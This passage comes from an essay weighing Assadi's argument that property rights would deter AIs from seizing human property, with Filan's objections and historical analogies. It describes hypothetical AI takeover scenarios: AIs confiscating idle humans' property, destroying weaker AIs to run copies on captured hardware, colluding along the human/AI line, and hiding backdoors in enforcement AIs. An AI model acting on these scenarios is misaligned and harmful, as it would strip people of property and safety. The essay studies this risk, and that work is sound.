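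| Agriculture | 7,292 | 5,838 | 3,282 | −44% |
| National income | 16,439 | 13,500 | 6,277 | −54% |

Assadi's figures are therefore about right, though national income had already fallen by 18 per cent during the First World War, and a civil war followed. But Markevich and Harrison think confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Half the fall in large-scale industry since 1913 came in 1918 alone, before the fiercest battles, and output fell most in the sectors the state nationalised. Peasants who expected to lose any surplus had no reason to grow more than they needed, much like the African villagers who feared armed caravans. Recovery began only in 1922, after the government again allowed private trade and small private industry.

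However, the Bolsheviks took property from people who were still producing. If AIs seized shares from an owner who did no work, the factory would have the same managers and machines the next day. Output would fall only if those managers, or others like them, expected to lose their own property too.

### Owners who produce nothing

Filan thinks AIs might not expect the seizure of human property to put their own at risk. They could adopt a simple rule that only those who do useful work keep their property. A useful AI would then have nothing to fear from the seizure of idle people's land and shares.

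Assadi replies that an AI may not stay useful. Suppose the least capable AIs still earn wages and have savings, but can see that newer models will eventually replace them. Once replaced, they would be in the same position as humans, so a rule that allowed taking property from owners who are no longer useful would ruin them. It would also ruin any AI that hoped to work for a while and then retire.

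The earlier example shows roughly how far ahead an AI would have to look. If people own 5 per cent of property, a rule of seizing property from owners who are no longer useful raises an AI's income from property by 5.3 per cent until the AI itself becomes useless and loses everything. At a δ of 0.95, the AI gains from this rule only if it expects to stay useful for more than about 58 years. A less patient AI would accept the rule even if it expected to stay useful for a shorter time.

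The most capable AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagines that they do 60 per cent of all work, weaker AIs do the other 40 per cent and people do none. Assadi thinks the most capable AIs would still hesitate to rob people, because the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher wages for working under the threat of seizure. Filan answers that the most capable AIs could destroy the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Conquest would then be more tempting for an AI than for a human, who can't fill conquered land with copies of himself.

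Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs that expected an attack could destroy their own computers first and leave nothing to steal. Assadi adds that small, cheap models may remain the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the conquerors would only have to rebuild them. Filan suspects that owners would protect computers better as the computers became more valuable, but that question was left open.

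Filan also applies the argument to people. If the strong held back for fear of being next, people who expected AIs to surpass them should have stopped killing pigs, to set a good example. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about such AIs, while AIs will know from the start that more capable ones are coming. But Filan has the impression that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about such AIs a great deal, aren't vegetarian either. Assadi also points out that pigs don't follow any rule against killing, so sparing them wouldn't uphold a rule that both sides share.

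A single breach might be enough to bring down a system that nearly every AI wanted to keep. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing some human property, and that one seizure would give the others less reason to hold back. With 200 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 63 per cent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but suggests that AIs might police each other to protect the system. Assadi can't dismiss the danger of a chain reaction, because that danger is also supposed to deter the first seizure.

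### When AIs would have no one to fear

Assadi accepts that the argument fails for a single AI that could do without everyone else, because it would have no other owners to worry about. Whether such an AI appears depends partly on how quickly AIs can improve their own software. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next, causing an explosion in progress, while below 1 progress fizzles out. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent years, but puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent because AIs would have to improve without many new chips or much outside data.

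The argument would also fail if many AIs could act as one, because they would no longer need property rights to coordinate. Assadi doubts they could, since hidden information or commitment problems can keep even perfectly rational parties from reaching a deal. AIs might show each other their code, but neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. They might jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

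AIs might instead coordinate imperfectly but still so much better than people that they left people out, as people leave out ants. Assadi borrows a reply from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argues that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, if they understood an offer. People can understand AIs' offers, at least the simpler ones. Someone selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon doesn't seize the ice cream. But the seller can also call the police, so this comparison assumes what Assadi needs to show.

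AIs could also agree to protect only each other's property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Grace's response to Hanson, explains why this would be dangerous. It is normally hard to organise a majority against a minority, since early plotters risk punishment and many potential allies could be in the next minority. An obvious dividing line, such as the one between humans and AIs, weakens both obstacles. Everyone can guess which side the others will take, and a seizure that stops at the line looks like a special case, so potential allies have less reason to fear being next. Grace therefore thinks people would be safer among many kinds of robots and mixtures of robots and humans, all under the same law.

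Assadi agrees that the line between humans and AIs matters and expects property rights to blur it. If the law denied rights to every AI, AIs would have an obvious reason to unite against people, and some slave revolts have ended in the indiscriminate killing of free people. With equal rights, future conflicts might instead set one mixed group of humans and AIs against another. But humans and AIs would still be easy to tell apart, whatever the law said.

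### Cherokees, Tasmanians and other conquered peoples

Writers who worry about AI often point out that technologically advanced societies have robbed and killed weaker ones. Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi also tells a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead.

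These examples offer little reassurance to idle owners, because the conquered people in both were still useful to their conquerors. The Mongols spared people whose work they could tax, and by Assadi's own account the Spanish kept Aztec royals because that made Mexico easier to govern.

The Cherokees lost almost all their land. President Thomas Jefferson had wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth as much land, and to give up the rest in partly forced sales. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and under President Andrew Jackson the United States broke its agreements and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was unjust and also irrational, because tribes further west learned not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly.

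Even if that is right, the fear spread to other Native Americans, who had good reason to expect the same treatment. Assadi doesn't claim that white Americans began to worry about their own farms. Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational, isn't reassuring either, because it would have taken most of the land.

Assadi thinks Tasmania comes closest to being a case where taking everything was rational. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies. Historians dispute how many, and whether fire-making was among them. When Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no central authority to negotiate with. After years of scattered killings on both sides, the Europeans removed the few remaining Tasmanians to a penal colony, where most died. A population of mixed descent survives.

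Assadi sees two differences between Tasmania and the future of people and AIs. In Tasmania, the technological gap was enormous from the start, and the two sides had never shared a system of property. Filan notes that the gap between people and AIs will presumably become that large too. Assadi expects that, if AI advances gradually, people and AIs will have lived under the same property law for a long time by then.

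### A test from foreign investment

This paragraph draws an inference from research on foreign investors, whom Assadi and Filan don't discuss. When a government seizes someone else's property, a foreign company has to decide whether it might be next, as an AI would after a seizure of human property. According to Wellhausen, between 1990 and 2013 governments in some 110 countries nationalised at least 150 foreign investments, and investors publicly sued governments well over 550 times. Yet foreigners had $6.6 trillion of direct investment in emerging economies by 2010. Companies tended to react when a government broke a contract with another company from their own country, and otherwise mostly carried on. Hajzler notes that investors also kept returning to mining and oil in countries that had nationalised those industries before, including Ecuador and Russia.

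This suggests that a seizure need not frighten other owners if they can easily tell that they aren't its targets. People and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart as Estonian and Russian companies. If AIs reacted to a seizure of human property as foreign investors do, the AIs most like people might worry, while the rest kept working and investing.

Assadi could answer that it matters whether an owner could later fall into the group whose property is taken. A Russian company doesn't expect to become Estonian, but a useful AI may well expect to become useless. The evidence from foreign investment therefore does little to weaken Assadi's reply about idle owners. It is a bigger problem for the claim that AIs would avoid a rule against humans as such, because no AI expects to become human.

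When a government breaks a contract with a company from one country, companies from other countries may also stay calm because they still have their own treaties and diplomats. AIs might have no comparable protection if the strongest AIs had just shown that they would ignore the law. Governments have usually taken only a small part of what foreigners owned, so a seizure of all human property might alarm other owners much more.

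Even a slight fear of losing their own property may be enough to deter AIs from seizing people's. If people own 5 per cent of property, an added risk of 0.28 per cent a year to an AI's own holdings cancels its gain from seizing theirs. Studies of foreign investment would probably miss a change in risk that small, so investors who appear indifferent could still be worried enough for Assadi's argument to work.

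### Giving AIs something to lose

Owning property might restrain AIs even if they didn't expect a seizure of human property to lead to seizures of their own. An AI with savings risks losing them if it joins a revolt, while one without rights has little to lose. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money and buy them, and it might get more that way than by fighting a war it could lose.

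Assadi would give these rights only to AIs with fairly consistent goals, and the best models did not yet qualify in early 2026. Such AIs could refuse work, earn wages and own land or shares. People could own anything except the AIs. A developer would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to give it some of their wages, so it would have a financial reason to make them friendly towards it.

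Filan objects that a developer able to train an AI to give away its wages could presumably train it to leave people alone, which would make the property rights unnecessary. Assadi replies that the first such AIs may be easy to align, but that values could drift over later generations, and people would need secure property by then. If alignment were hard from the start, developers couldn't expect to get their money back and would have less reason to build such AIs.

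Assadi's rough, off-the-cuff guess was that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or enslavement is 5 to 10 per cent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy and so has no use for anyone else's property rights. The estimates exclude smaller losses. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose their property in them.
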